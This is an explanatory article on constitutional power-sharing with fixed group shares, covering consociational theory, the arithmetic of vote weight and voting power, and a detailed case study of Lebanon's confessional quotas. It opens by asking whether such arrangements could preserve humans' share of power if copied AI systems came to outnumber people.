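# Power-sharing with fixed group shares, and whether it could guarantee humans a share of power alongside AI

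## What it means to fix a group's share of power

Power-sharing with fixed group shares is a constitutional arrangement in which a religious, ethnic or language group holds a set proportion of seats, offices or votes, however much its population changes. Lebanon divides its parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. Belgium divides its federal ministers equally between Dutch and French speakers, and Bosnia and Herzegovina gives one seat in a three-member presidency to each of three peoples of very unequal size. The arrangement also interests people who think about artificial intelligence, because programs can be copied quickly and cheaply, so AI systems could outnumber humans far faster than births or migration have ever changed a population.

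The ordinary democratic rule is one person, one vote. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996), which interprets the article on political participation in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires that within each country's electoral system one elector's vote "should be equal to the vote of another". Under that rule, a group has only the seats its members' votes win, and if it shrinks from half of the electorate to a third, the law does not preserve its number of seats. With a fixed share, the constitution sets the group's portion first, and the weight of each member's vote then depends on how many members the group has.

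### Consociation

The case for departing from equal votes starts with a group that expects to lose every election. Where people vote by religion or language, a majority that holds together can govern alone indefinitely, and the minority's equal votes never change anything. Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, accepts that such majority control can keep the peace for a while, as it did in Northern Ireland for four decades until violence broke out in the late 1960s. But he regards it as majoritarian dictatorship and doubts that it can last.

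The alternative is consociation, a democracy in which the leaders of a divided society's main groups govern jointly. Arend Lijphart, the political scientist most closely associated with it, credits the economist Arthur Lewis with the first modern analysis of the model, in a 1965 book on West Africa. Lewis argued that the majority rule that Britain and other colonial powers left behind served ethnically divided countries badly, and he recommended broad coalitions, proportional elections and federal autonomy. He based this on what such societies seemed to need and cited no working example. Lijphart and others then found examples in the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon.

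Lijphart's book of 1977 gave consociation four features, which Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, list as follows:

- a grand coalition, meaning a government that includes parties from the different groups;
- segmental autonomy, under which each group runs its own affairs, above all in cultural matters;
- proportionality in the voting system and in public employment;
- a minority veto.

Scholars do not fully agree on how to rank them. According to Stojanović's *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes* (2018), Lijphart later treated joint government and autonomy as primary and the other two as secondary, while Brendan O'Leary considers the veto common in consociation but not necessary to it.

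The third feature requires distinguishing a fixed share from a proportional one. If a group falls from 40 per cent of the voters to 25 per cent, a proportional rule eventually reduces its seats to match, while a fixed share keeps them at 40 per cent. The two shares often differ even when the settlement is made, and any initial match is lost as the groups' numbers change. Consociational theory as such therefore does not call for fixed shares, and some consociations have none.

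According to Lijphart, the two most important conditions favouring consociation are that no group forms a majority and that the groups are roughly equal in wealth and social position. A fixed share meant to protect a small group from a large one would therefore have to work where Lijphart thinks conditions are worst. Among the classic cases of power-sharing, Wolff and Cordell count Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and (so far) Belgium as having had long periods of stability, and Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia as not. But these countries differ in so many other ways that this list alone cannot show what the institutions contributed.

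### Naming the groups in advance

A constitution can provide for power-sharing without naming the groups. For example, it can let any party with a tenth of the seats claim ministries. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call this the liberal form of power-sharing, which rewards whichever parties or groups win votes, ethnic or otherwise. In the corporate form, the law names the groups and guarantees their shares before anyone votes. Lijphart calls the liberal form self-determination and the corporate form pre-determination.

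A fixed share of power, in the strict sense, requires both naming the groups and freezing their shares. These are separate decisions, although they often go together. The Italian province of South Tyrol, for example, names three language groups but divides public posts among them in proportion to their size in the census.

Lijphart prefers the liberal form and, according to Stojanović, found seven advantages in it and one "genuine drawback". The advantages that matter most here concern individuals. Pre-determination usually assigns people to groups, and some of them object to the label. Open elections give the same chance to large groups, small groups and people who reject organising politics by group. The drawback is that a minority cannot get more than its proportional share. A group that expects to shrink wants over-representation, so for that group the drawback could easily outweigh the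 seven advantages.

There may be ways round the problem. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* explores electoral systems that would favour minorities without naming them, including one that caps seats. But under a cap, the minority's gains would depend on how the majority organises itself. If the cap applies to parties, a majority group can split its voters between two parties and keep both under the limit.

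The main argument for the corporate form is that frightened negotiators are unlikely to accept anything less than a guarantee. McCulloch, in *Consociational Settlements in Deeply Divided Societies* (2014), points out that groups usually negotiate these settlements when group identity is most salient and most divisive. A liberal settlement may therefore never come into force, even if it is the better constitution. But the corporate form also fixes one configuration of groups in place. McCulloch connects this with long delays in forming governments and, in some countries, with a hardening of the divisions the settlement was meant to manage.

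Iraq has become a discouraging test case for the liberal side. Its 2005 constitution is liberal and its national power-sharing was temporary. *Iraq’s Constitution of 2005* traces the country's political troubles in part to that combination, which it calls consociationalism "light". Dodge (2020), in *Iraq’s informal consociationalism and its problems*, finds that unwritten rules, along with exclusion and systematically sanctioned corruption, came to govern how governments were formed anyway. Iraq had so many other sources of disorder that neither study can settle the general argument, but Dodge's account shows that politicians may go on dividing offices by group even when the constitution does not require it. McCulloch (2020), in *Consociational Power-Sharing Performance*, recommends a hybrid with enough corporate guarantees to reassure the main groups and enough liberal rules to let other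 people in.

This literature uses the name "Others" for citizens who belong to none of the groups that the constitution names, or who refuse to declare a group. Stojanović includes members of small ethnic groups, such as the Roma in Bosnia, and people with parents from two different groups who do not wish to choose. He also includes people who could name a group but decline to on principle, known in South Tyrol's politics as "ethnic objectors", as well as naturalised immigrants and even small minorities with a few reserved seats, such as the Twa in Burundi. In Bosnia, Others lose the right to stand for the highest offices, and in the Northern Ireland Assembly, their representatives' votes lose some of their weight. The corporate method itself creates this difficulty, because the law cannot reserve a seat for a group without some way of deciding who is in it.

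### What a constitution can fix

Seats are the simplest thing to divide, because a chamber with a hundred of them can match almost any ratio. A presidency held by one person cannot be split, so the drafters must either compensate the other groups with other offices, as in Lebanon, or have several people share the presidency, as in Bosnia. Reserved offices also carry a risk that reserved seats do not, because an amendment can move powers from the president to the cabinet and leave the group with a much weaker office. Ministries raise a similar problem, since a group can hold half of them without holding half of the important ones.

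Some constitutions extend the shares to public jobs, either throughout the administration or only at the top. These shares conflict most directly with individual rights, because the person who loses out is a specific applicant for a post. The UN Human Rights Committee requires "objective and reasonable" criteria for appointment and promotion, but allows affirmative measures in appropriate cases to secure equal access.

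A group veto lets a named group's representatives block a decision. McCulloch describes three ways to build one: a minority caucus can oppose the motion, a qualified majority can be set high enough to need every group's consent, or a quorum rule can stop business when one group stays away. A double majority, which requires a majority within each group as well as overall, has much the same effect. Unlike seat shares, vetoes have no size, so a group of 5 per cent can block as much as a group of 50 per cent with the same veto.

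Finally, the rules must settle who votes for whom. Each group can elect only its own representatives on a separate roll, or all voters can vote together on an open roll. Fiji's 1997 constitution used both, according to International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*. Voters on four separate rolls (Fijians, Indians, Rotumans and everyone else) elected 46 of the 71 members, and voters of all communities elected the other 25 on an open roll. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, notes that most countries that had separate rolls, including Fiji, have given them up. Separate rolls guaranteed representation, but candidates had no reason to seek support outside their own community, and officials had trouble defining who belonged to which group. New Zealand still has an optional separate roll for Maori voters.

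On a common roll, all citizens vote for all seats, including the reserved ones. This gives candidates a reason to be moderate, but it also means a group can hold a seat without controlling who fills it. Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* (2019), illustrates this with Lebanon, where the law reserves seats by religion but voters of every religion in a district help to fill them. A mainly Maronite district with two seats reserved for Maronites, the largest Christian community, might be merged into a larger district with a Muslim majority. The seats would still be reserved for Maronites, but Muslim voters could then decide which Maronites sit in them. The same can happen without a boundary change if the group shrinks, so control of a fixed share can gradually pass to the group it was meant to protect against.

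The Swiss canton of Bern has used a rule that falls between the two rolls since 1994. One seat in the cantonal government is reserved for a French speaker from the Bernese Jura. Bogaards explains that it goes to the candidate with the highest geometric mean of two vote shares, one from the Bernese Jura and one from the whole canton, so a candidate needs some support in both places to win. Suppose one candidate wins 64 per cent in the Jura and 16 per cent in the canton, and a rival wins 25 and 49. The first scores √(64 × 16) = 32 and the second √(25 × 49) = 35, so the rival takes the seat. A candidate with 4 per cent in the Jura and 49 in the canton would score only 14.

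### The arithmetic of a fixed share

Relative vote weight measures how much representation one member of a group has compared with one member of the rest of the population. Let p be the group's share of the population and s its share of the seats. Each member of the group then has representation in proportion to s/p, and each person outside it in proportion to (1 − s)/(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives

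relative vote weight = s(1 − p) / p(1 − s).

The table shows the weight of a vote in a group with half of the seats, and in one with 30 per cent, at different population shares. A weight of 1 means equal votes.

| Group's share of population | Weight with 50% of seats | Weight with 30% of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.86 |
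| 1% | 99 | 42.4 |

As a group's share of the population falls, the weight of each member's vote rises slowly at first and then very fast, with no upper limit. For a group with half of the seats, a fall from 50 to 40 per cent of the population adds half a vote per member, and a fall from 20 to 10 per cent adds five. With s at one half, the formula reduces to (1 − p)/p, which is the number of people outside the group for each person in it, so the weight can rise without the group losing anyone. If two groups of one million share a country, their members have equal votes. If the second group grows to nine million, each vote in the first counts as much as nine in the second.

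The 30 per cent column also shows that a fixed share limits a group's power as well as protecting it. A group with 30 per cent of the seats and half of the population has less than half a vote per head, and will want to renegotiate its share. The formula treats the population as two groups, so it leaves out Others, and it measures only seats per person.

### Why a share of seats is not a share of power

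Suppose a chamber has 100 seats, split between a bloc of 60 and a bloc of 40, and each bloc always votes as one. If decisions need a simple majority of 51, the larger bloc can pass whatever it likes and the smaller bloc has no influence. Raising the threshold to two-thirds, or 67 votes, gives the smaller bloc an equal say with the same 40 seats, because neither bloc can then pass anything without the other.

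In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each voter's share of power. They wanted, among other things, to predict how well a proposed system would protect minority interests. Their index is based on voters joining a proposal one at a time. In any given order, the pivotal voter is the one who first brings the total up to the required number. A voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal, and the indices of all voters add up to 1. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains why being pivotal is an advantage. If the keenest supporters join first, the pivotal voter is the least enthusiastic one whose support the proposal still needs, and so the one who can ask for concessions.

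With two blocs there are only two orders. Under simple majority, the bloc of 60 is pivotal in both, because it reaches 51 alone and the bloc of 40 does not. Its index is 1 and the smaller bloc's is 0. Under the two-thirds rule, neither bloc is large enough alone, so whichever comes second is pivotal, and each has an index of one half.

The result depends heavily on the blocs holding together. If the bloc of 60 splits into parties of 35 and 25 under simple majority, any two of the three parties can pass a decision. Each then has an index of one third, so the bloc of 40 has gained influence without gaining a seat or a veto. Napel uses the same structure to show how misleading vote shares can be, since three voters with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes have identical power under simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule, the parties of 40 and 35 need each other to pass a decision, and the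 party of 25 is never pivotal.

A group can also be over-represented and have no power. *Voting power*, a blog post from Numbers and Shapes, describes the voting weights of the early European Economic Community. West Germany had about 160 times Luxembourg's population but only four times its votes, so Luxembourg had about forty times as many votes per person. But a decision needed 12 votes, and every other member state had an even number. The other states' votes could therefore never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's single vote would have changed the result, so its voting power was zero.

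When a chamber has two cohesive blocs, the smaller one has voting power only if it can block decisions. In a chamber of 100 with a two-thirds rule, it needs 34 seats to do so. The 34th seat gives it an equal say, and the next fifteen add nothing to its power index. A minority negotiating a settlement could therefore gain more from a higher threshold than from a larger share, provided that its share is large enough to block and the majority cannot later change the rule.

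The index is a limited guide to real politics. It is an a priori measure, and Napel warns that friendships, rhetorical skill and the actual alignment of interests may matter more in any particular vote. It also rates the two-thirds chamber as perfectly balanced, but in practice a rule that lets either bloc stop a decision favours the bloc that is content with existing law.

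## Lebanon: seats and offices divided by religion

Lebanon's parliament has 128 seats, 64 for Christians and 64 for Muslims, and the law divides each half among sects. The president is always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. The country has kept shares of this kind since independence in 1943 and has changed the ratio between Christians and Muslims only once, at the end of a civil war.

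### The 6:5 ratio

The practice is older than the state. After a war between Druze and Maronites in 1860, the Ottoman Empire gave Mount Lebanon an administrative council with seats for its six main sects in proportion to their numbers (Bahout 2016, *The Unraveling of Lebanon’s Taif Agreement*). In 1920, France enlarged this mainly Christian and Druze territory into the present country, adding a large Muslim population.

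Lebanon held its last census in 1932, under French rule. The results showed a narrow Christian majority among residents, but critics have long disputed whom the officials counted. The officials recorded emigrants as well as residents, and most emigrants were Christian. They also left some inhabitants without citizenship, including many Bedouin and Kurds, who were mostly Muslim. A count of everyone living in the country might have shown no Christian majority.

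These figures nevertheless became the basis of the National Pact, an unwritten agreement that President Bechara el-Khoury and Prime Minister Riad al-Solh made in 1943. Under the pact, Christians were to stop looking to France for protection, and Muslims were to give up the idea of merging Lebanon into a larger Arab state. It also gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats, with the same ratio in the cabinet and the civil service. *The Distribution of Power in the Lebanese Parliament Revisited* (Diss and Steffen, 2017) lists the sizes of the chamber over the following decades as 55, 77, 44, 66 and, from 1960, 99. All of these are multiples of eleven, so the ratio could hold exactly each time. In the chamber of 99, Christians had 54 seats and Muslims had 45.

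The pact also settled who would hold the three top offices. This unwritten rule is still in force, although the written seat ratio has changed. The presidency was by far the strongest of the three offices, because the president chose the prime minister and presided over the cabinet. Maronites also led the army, the central bank and military intelligence.

If the two groups were equal in size, the 6:5 ratio would give each Christian 1.2 times as much representation as each Muslim. This advantage would rise to about 1.5 times if Christians fell to 45 per cent of the population, and to 1.8 times at 40 per cent. The Christian share did fall, which Diss and Steffen attribute to Christian emigration and higher birth rates among Muslims, especially the Shia. They say Muslims had become the majority by the 1970s at the latest.

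### The ratio and the civil war

Civil war broke out in April 1975 and lasted until 1990. According to Diss and Steffen, most political scientists count the outdated ratio among the main causes. Muslims had been pressing for reform since the 1960s, but they held only 45 of the 99 seats. No reform could pass without the votes of Christian deputies, whose community stood to lose from it. The reforms that governments did carry out in the 1960s all kept the 6:5 ratio.

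The ratio cannot easily explain why war came in 1975, however, because it had been in place for 32 years and populations change slowly. The Palestinian armed groups better explain the timing. In the Cairo Agreement of 1969, Lebanon allowed them to operate from its territory, and their numbers grew after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Their raids on Israel brought Israeli reprisals on Lebanese villages. Many Muslims and leftists supported the Palestinians, while Christian parties built up militias against them. The war is usually dated from an attack by Christian gunmen on a bus carrying Palestinians.

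Foreign intervention explains more about the war's length than about its outbreak. Syria sent troops in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and again in 1982. Inequality, however, already existed when the war began. The south and the Bekaa valley, where many Shia lived, were much poorer than Beirut and Mount Lebanon, and in 1974 the Shia cleric Musa al-Sadr founded a mass movement "of the deprived". Bahout argues that consociations need a peaceful region and an economy that keeps the communities in rough balance, and that Lebanon had neither before 1975.

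The 6:5 ratio was probably not the main thing the two sides were fighting about. In February 1976, early in the war, President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed reform plan that included an equal division of parliament. The offer did little to end the war, partly because the left now wanted to abolish the sectarian system altogether and partly because the armed groups had other reasons to fight. Some of the worst later fighting was also within communities, between rival Shia movements and between rival Maronite forces, and a dispute over Christian and Muslim seats cannot explain it.

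The ratio still mattered because it weakened the state's response. The army had a Maronite commander and answered to a Maronite president, so many Muslims saw any use of it against the Palestinians as the act of one side, and the cabinet could not agree on using it. The ratio was probably a real grievance and an obstacle to compromise, but it probably would not have caused a war without the Palestinian question. The lack of any peaceful way to revise the ratio is harder to excuse, since Muslims had asked for a larger share in peacetime and received it only after more than fourteen years of war.

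### The Taif Agreement

In 1989, the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed on a new division. The text published by UN Peacemaker (2024) enlarges the chamber to 108 seats and divides them equally between Christians and Muslims, with each half shared among the sects in proportion to their size. Parliament wrote the changes into the constitution in 1990, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*. The nine new seats raised the Muslim total from 45 to 54, equal to the Christian total, without taking any seats from Christians. Lawmakers enlarged the chamber again, to 128, before the 1992 election.

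The seat numbers from Diss and Steffen show how the change affected each community. Druze and Alawites count as Muslims for this purpose.

| Community | Seats, 1960–1972 elections | Seats since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 30 | 34 |
| Greek Orthodox | 11 | 14 |
| Greek Catholic | 6 | 8 |
| Armenians and other Christians | 7 | 8 |
| **All Christians** | **54** | **64** |
| Sunni | 20 | 27 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 |
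| Druze | 6 | 8 |
| Alawite | 0 | 2 |
| **All Muslims** | **45** | **64** |

Christians lost more in the executive than in parliament. The Maronites kept the presidency, but the agreement moved much of its power to the cabinet and the prime minister, and also strengthened the speaker. Young (2025), in *A Path Toward Hezbollah’s Disarmament?*, describes administrative decentralisation as the compensation Christians received for this loss. He considers it incomplete, because local authorities with no money of their own still depend on the central government.

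Taif also confirmed that the arrangement was meant to be temporary. Under Article 24 of the constitution, as published in OLIR's *Costituzione 23 maggio 1926*, equal representation lasts only until the chamber enacts an electoral law "on a non-confessional basis". Under Article 22, once voters elect a parliament on that basis, a Senate will represent the religious communities, with authority over major national issues only. The preamble, in Right of Assembly's *1926 Constitution of Lebanon (as amended) (English translation)*, makes eliminating political sectarianism "a basic national objective".

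Article 95 concerns the executive and the civil service. According to Annahar's *The Lebanese constitution*, the original article of 1926 divided public posts among the communities "temporarily and in pursuit of justice and harmony". The arrangement is now a hundred years old. Since 1990, the article has required the first parliament with equal numbers of Christians and Muslims to take steps towards abolishing political sectarianism, and a national committee, chaired by the president, to propose how. In the meantime, it limits civil service quotas to the highest grade of posts, which Christians and Muslims share equally.

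BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026), part of a German series on democracy and governance, confirms that Lebanon has never carried out the plan for a non-sectarian parliament and a Senate. The constitution sets no deadline, and the politicians who would make the decision face no penalty for delaying. They are deputies who owe their seats to the existing quotas, and party leaders who speak for their communities because the law organises politics by community.

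For the first fifteen years, the settlement also had an outside guarantor, a foreign state that deters the parties from breaking it. Syria kept troops in Lebanon until 2005 and settled disputes between the Lebanese parties, although Bahout argues that it also made some of them worse. He attributes much of the paralysis since then to Syria's departure. The equal division survived the withdrawal, so it did not depend solely on a foreign army.

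### Population and the weight of a vote

Nobody knows exactly how many Lebanese are Christian. In recent years the US State Department's reports on religious freedom, which rely on a Beirut firm called Statistics Lebanon, have put Christians at roughly a third of citizens, Sunnis and Shia at a little under a third each, and the Druze at a few per cent. The voter register, which records each citizen's sect, shows similar shares. Both sources cover citizens only, and the register includes many people who live abroad. *Lebanon, by the Numbers*, an article from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, puts Christians below half without giving a narrower estimate. A reasonable working estimate of the Christian share is 30 to 40 per cent.

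With half of the seats, Christians have a relative vote weight of 1.5 if they are 40 per cent of citizens, 2 if they are a third and 2.33 if they are 30 per cent. Under the old 6:5 ratio, the weights would be 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. The change at Taif therefore cut the Christian advantage by one sixth, whatever the true population shares. If Christians were about half of the country in 1943 and are about a third now, their advantage has still grown from 1.2 to 2 despite that change. A one-time correction to a fixed share does not last if the population keeps shifting in the same direction.

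Representation is also unequal within the Muslim half. Taif requires proportional shares among the sects, but Sunnis and Shia have 27 seats each, and no official figures exist to check whether this is proportional. Andraos and Jaroudi (2025), in *Lebanon's 2026 elections*, a report for the broadcaster LBCI, put the number of Shia voters in 2022 at about 542,000 of 1.95 million, or 28 per cent. The Shia have 21 per cent of the seats, so a Shia vote carried about 0.7 times the weight of a vote from anyone else. This figure is rough because turnout differs between communities.

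### Why there has been no new census

A new census would be easy enough to carry out. In 2017, the government counted the Palestinians living in refugee camps and similar settlements, and its statistical office surveys Lebanese households without asking about religion. But a census is politically difficult because an official count would give some communities a strong argument for a larger share and weaken the case of others. Christian leaders have the most to lose, but Sunni and Shia leaders would also take a risk, because a census would show which of their communities is larger. Belgium abolished its language census for similar reasons.

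Population numbers remain highly political in Lebanon, although a fixed share should in principle make them less important, since births and naturalisations cannot change it. They still matter because the ratio changed once and could change again, and population would be the first argument in any new negotiation.

This affects policy on the Palestinian refugees, most of whom are Sunni Muslims, so naturalising them would enlarge the Muslim majority. UNRWA, the UN agency responsible for them, has registered close to half a million in Lebanon, although the 2017 count found only about 174,000. The same preamble that promises an end to sectarianism also forbids their permanent settlement ("no inhabitation" in Right of Assembly's translation). Lebanese law excludes Palestinians from a number of professions and, since 2001, from buying property. Fear for the religious balance is only part of the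 explanation, since Muslim parties also oppose permanent settlement and many Palestinians see it as giving up their claim to return. But Lebanon naturalised many Christian Palestinians in the 1950s, which suggests that religion played a considerable part.

Nationality law raises the same problem. Under a 1925 decree, a Lebanese father passes his nationality to his children, but a Lebanese mother married to a foreigner generally does not. Opponents of reform point to women married to Palestinians and Syrians, whose children would mostly be Muslim. In 2018, the foreign minister, Gebran Bassil, who led a large Christian party, proposed letting mothers pass on their nationality unless the father came from a neighbouring country. A 2015 law made it easier for descendants of emigrants to claim citizenship through the male line. Christian parties had sought this change because so many emigrants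 were Christian. Counting seats misses the harm that the fixed ratio does to Lebanese women who cannot pass on their nationality, and to their children.

### Who elects the Christian members

Only members of a sect can stand for its seats, but Lebanon uses a common roll, so voters of all sects vote together. Muslim voters can therefore decide who fills the Christian seats in districts where they are the majority. Christian parties have complained about this since the 1990s, when district boundaries let Muslim voters decide many Christian seats.

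Under the common roll, two neighbours of different religions vote in the same district for the same seats, so their ballots count equally. The vote weights above therefore mean that Christians have more representatives per person, but not necessarily that Christian voters have more influence over who those representatives are. The Christian advantage shrinks the more Christian members depend on Muslim voters.

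The main Christian parties have at times supported the "Orthodox" law, which was first proposed in 2013, according to L'Orient Today's *Electoral law*. It would make the country a single district and allow people to vote only for candidates of their own sect. Voters would then be on separate rolls, and the unequal weights would apply to their ballots. If Christians were a third of voters, they would still elect half of the parliament, so a Christian's vote would count twice as much as a Muslim's. CDDRL criticises the plan for this inequality and because candidates would no longer need votes from outside their own sect.

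The electoral law of 2017 introduced proportional representation and reduced the number of districts from 26 to 15. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), most districts have a clear religious majority, and Beirut has one mostly Muslim district and one mostly Christian one. Voters of all religions still share a common roll, but more Christian members now come from districts where most voters are Christian. Andraos and Jaroudi report that Christian representation improved significantly under this law. The law also created six extra seats for citizens abroad, one for each major confession, but International IDEA (2025) reports that the authorities never set up the constituency.

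### Measuring each community's voting power

Diss and Steffen examine whether the communities' seats correspond to their power in parliament. They use the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which defines a voter's power as the fraction of all possible combinations of the other voters' yes and no votes in which that voter's choice decides the result. Unlike the Shapley-Shubik index, this measure does not depend on the order in which voters join a proposal.

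The measure treats each community as a single voter with as many votes as it has seats. In the present chamber, an ordinary law needs 65 votes if all 128 members take part. The Maronites, with 34, decide the result whenever the other communities together cast between 31 and 64 votes in favour. With fewer than 31 votes from the others, the proposal fails even with Maronite support, and with more than 64 it passes without the Maronites. For a simple majority, the measure gives the three largest communities the following values.

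| Community | Power before Taif | Power since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Sunni | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Shia | 0.36 | 0.42 |

On this measure, Taif made a moderate difference, and the Maronites remained the most powerful community. The result changes if all Christians vote together and all Muslims vote together. Before Taif, a united Christian bloc of 54 could pass any ordinary law alone, and a united Muslim bloc had no power. With 64 seats each, neither side can reach a majority of 65 without the other. If the blocs hold, Christians went from complete control to an equal veto by losing less than five percentage points of their share of seats.

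Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, or 86 of 128 votes, so any 43 members can block an amendment. Christians hold 21 more seats than that. If their share of seats matched their estimated third of the population, they would hold 42 or 43. They might then keep their veto over the constitution, but a single defection or any further decline would end it.

In practice, neither the communities nor the two religions vote as blocs. When Diss and Steffen wrote, parliament had two large alliances, known as March 8 and March 14 after the dates of rival demonstrations in 2005, and each contained both Christians and Muslims. Diss and Steffen found that some of the parties and communities in these alliances would have had more voting power if the alliances had dissolved. But their measure of voting power is based on treating every combination of votes as equally likely, so it leaves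 out shared policy, money and foreign support, which were the main reasons for joining an alliance.

### Vacancies, vetoes and patronage

Lebanon had no president from May 2014 to October 2016, and again from October 2022 to January 2025. The second vacancy began when Michel Aoun's term expired and ended when parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun. Parliament elects the president by a two-thirds vote in the first round or a simple majority in later rounds. By convention, two-thirds of members must be present for the session to take place, so any 43 deputies can block an election by staying away, even when a candidate has the majority needed to win in the second round.

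Reserving the presidency for a Maronite made these vacancies more damaging, because an empty presidency leaves the Maronites without their main share of the state while the Sunni prime minister and Shia speaker continue to work. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon’s Rahi Slams Parliament for ‘Eliminating’ Maronites* reported that during the second vacancy Bechara al-Rahi, the Maronite patriarch, objected to the caretaker government and parliament continuing to make appointments and pass laws. He argued that electing a president was the only necessary business. Reserving an office for a group does not make its members agree on who should fill it. Rival Maronite leaders each preferred a vacancy to the other's candidate, so the deputies who kept the presidency empty included Christians as well as Muslims.

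Parties have also held vetoes within the cabinet. In May 2008, the Shia party Hezbollah and its allies took control of much of west Beirut by force after the government moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network. A settlement reached in Doha, the capital of Qatar, ended the fighting, according to PA-X, a database of peace agreements. The agreement, reprinted by the Geneva institute DCAF (2009), gave the parliamentary majority 16 of 30 ministers, the opposition 11 and the president 3. Major cabinet decisions require two-thirds of the ministers, or 20, so the opposition's 11 could block them. Lebanese politicians call this veto the blocking third. The opposition could also bring down the government, because under the constitution a cabinet falls when more than a third of its ministers resign. In January 2011, eleven ministers resigned and Saad Hariri's government fell.

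The blocking third was not strictly a group veto, because it belonged to a coalition of parties that included a large Christian one. Shia leaders had claimed something closer to a group veto in 2006, when all the Shia ministers resigned and their parties declared the remaining cabinet illegitimate. They relied on another clause of the preamble, which denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the pact of coexistence. On their reading, any major community can disable a government by leaving it. *Political Rights of Religious Communities*, a report from the Library of Congress, notes that negotiators made some of these agreements outside the normal constitutional process and that the written constitution does not fully include them. The parties therefore often disagree about what the rules are and how to use them.

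Patronage is the most widespread problem. In February 2026, the prime minister, Nawaf Salam, complained that quotas extend through the administration "even to the lowest ranks", according to L'Orient Today's *Salam calls for establishment of Senate and Parliament 'free from sectarian constraints'* (2026). This goes well beyond Article 95, which limits quotas to the highest grade. Sect leaders give public jobs to their followers, who then have good reason to keep supporting them. Bahout argues that power-sharing almost necessarily produces this trade in spoils and that corruption became an accepted part of political life. BTI describes politicians and senior officials plundering public resources after the war.

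Many countries have patronage without religious quotas, so abolishing the quotas would not necessarily end it. But the quotas give the people who run it a defence. A leader under investigation or an official who loses a post can claim that their community's share of the state is under attack. The smallest communities gain least from the quotas. Salam noted that their members can usually rise no higher than minister, however able they are.

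### The postponed election and the dispute over ending the quotas

Parliament has repeatedly put off elections. The members elected in 2009 were due to face voters again in 2013 but stayed in office until 2018. They cited the war in Syria and their failure to agree on an electoral law. Agreement was difficult partly because district boundaries determine which community's voters control the reserved seats.

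The next postponement came on 9 March 2026, during a war in Lebanon itself, when parliament extended its term by two years and moved the election from May 2026 to May 2028. Elimam and Choukeir (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lebanon parliament extends its own mandate for two years as war intensifies* that Hezbollah had fired rockets and drones at Israel a week earlier, that Israel had responded with heavy bombardment, and that politicians had been considering an extension even before the fighting. International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026) lists the official reasons as insecurity, the displacement of part of the population and the difficulty of organising a national vote. On 7 April, the Constitutional Council unanimously rejected the appeals against the delay but advised shortening the extension if conditions allowed.

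Parliament voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to postpone the elections by two years. Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years* lists three large Christian parties among the opponents: the Lebanese Forces, the Kataeb and the Free Patriotic Movement. Hezbollah's members voted in favour. The Christian parties accepted that an election in May was impossible but wanted a shorter delay, according to L'Orient Today (2026). Christians held half of the seats but could not veto the decision, because it needed only a simple majority and some Christian members did not belong to these parties. By October, there was talk of a further extension to 2030, although Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or political agreement behind it.

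The postponed election has become part of a larger dispute over whether to end sectarian seats. The dispute began in 2025, after the government decided that only the state should hold weapons, which would require Hezbollah to disarm. Nabih Berri, the Shia speaker of parliament, called for carrying out Taif "from A to Z", as L'Orient Today's *Berri* reported, and proposed a Senate and a parliament without religious quotas. One bill would give the Senate 46 members, divided equally between Christians and Muslims. *Political and economic developments*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), states that on 24 September 2025 members of Hezbollah and of Berri's party, Amal, suggested linking disarmament to the full implementation of Taif, and that Christian leaders responded by calling for decentralisation or federalism.

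Berri is asking for what the constitution already promises, yet many Christians regard it as a threat. Without quotas, the number of Christian members would depend on votes, and a Senate limited to major national issues would protect Christians on fewer matters than half the seats in parliament do. Some observers suspect that Hezbollah supports the reform because it expects Christians to reject it, which would give Hezbollah a reason to keep its weapons. Young thinks a bargain is possible if Christians receive real local autonomy, including control over money. He also warns that decentralisation could leave each community under a sectarian boss with no local rivals. At present, the leaders at least have to compromise with one another.

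The two sides disagree most directly about whether disarmament or constitutional reform should come first. Young argues that Hezbollah must disarm first, because communities cannot negotiate a constitution fairly when only one of them has an army. Hezbollah worries that it would give up its weapons and then receive nothing, which bargaining theorists call a commitment problem. On 5 October 2026, a parliamentary subcommittee met to discuss draft electoral laws, some of which were based on Taif and included a Senate. Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026) reported that George Adwan of the Lebanese Forces said his party could not discuss a new law "until after we resolve the weapons issue". He wanted an early election under the existing law instead, with its quotas intact.

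Almost two months later, the argument was still unresolved. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026), published on 29 November, describes three politicians and clerics who all appealed to Taif but asked for different things. The Shia mufti Ahmad Kabalan wanted a parliament elected without religious quotas, and Ali al-Khatib, another senior Shia cleric, put Israel's withdrawal from Lebanese territory first. Michel Moawad, a Maronite member of parliament, wanted the state to carry out decisions it had already made.

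## Bosnia and Herzegovina: equal power for three peoples

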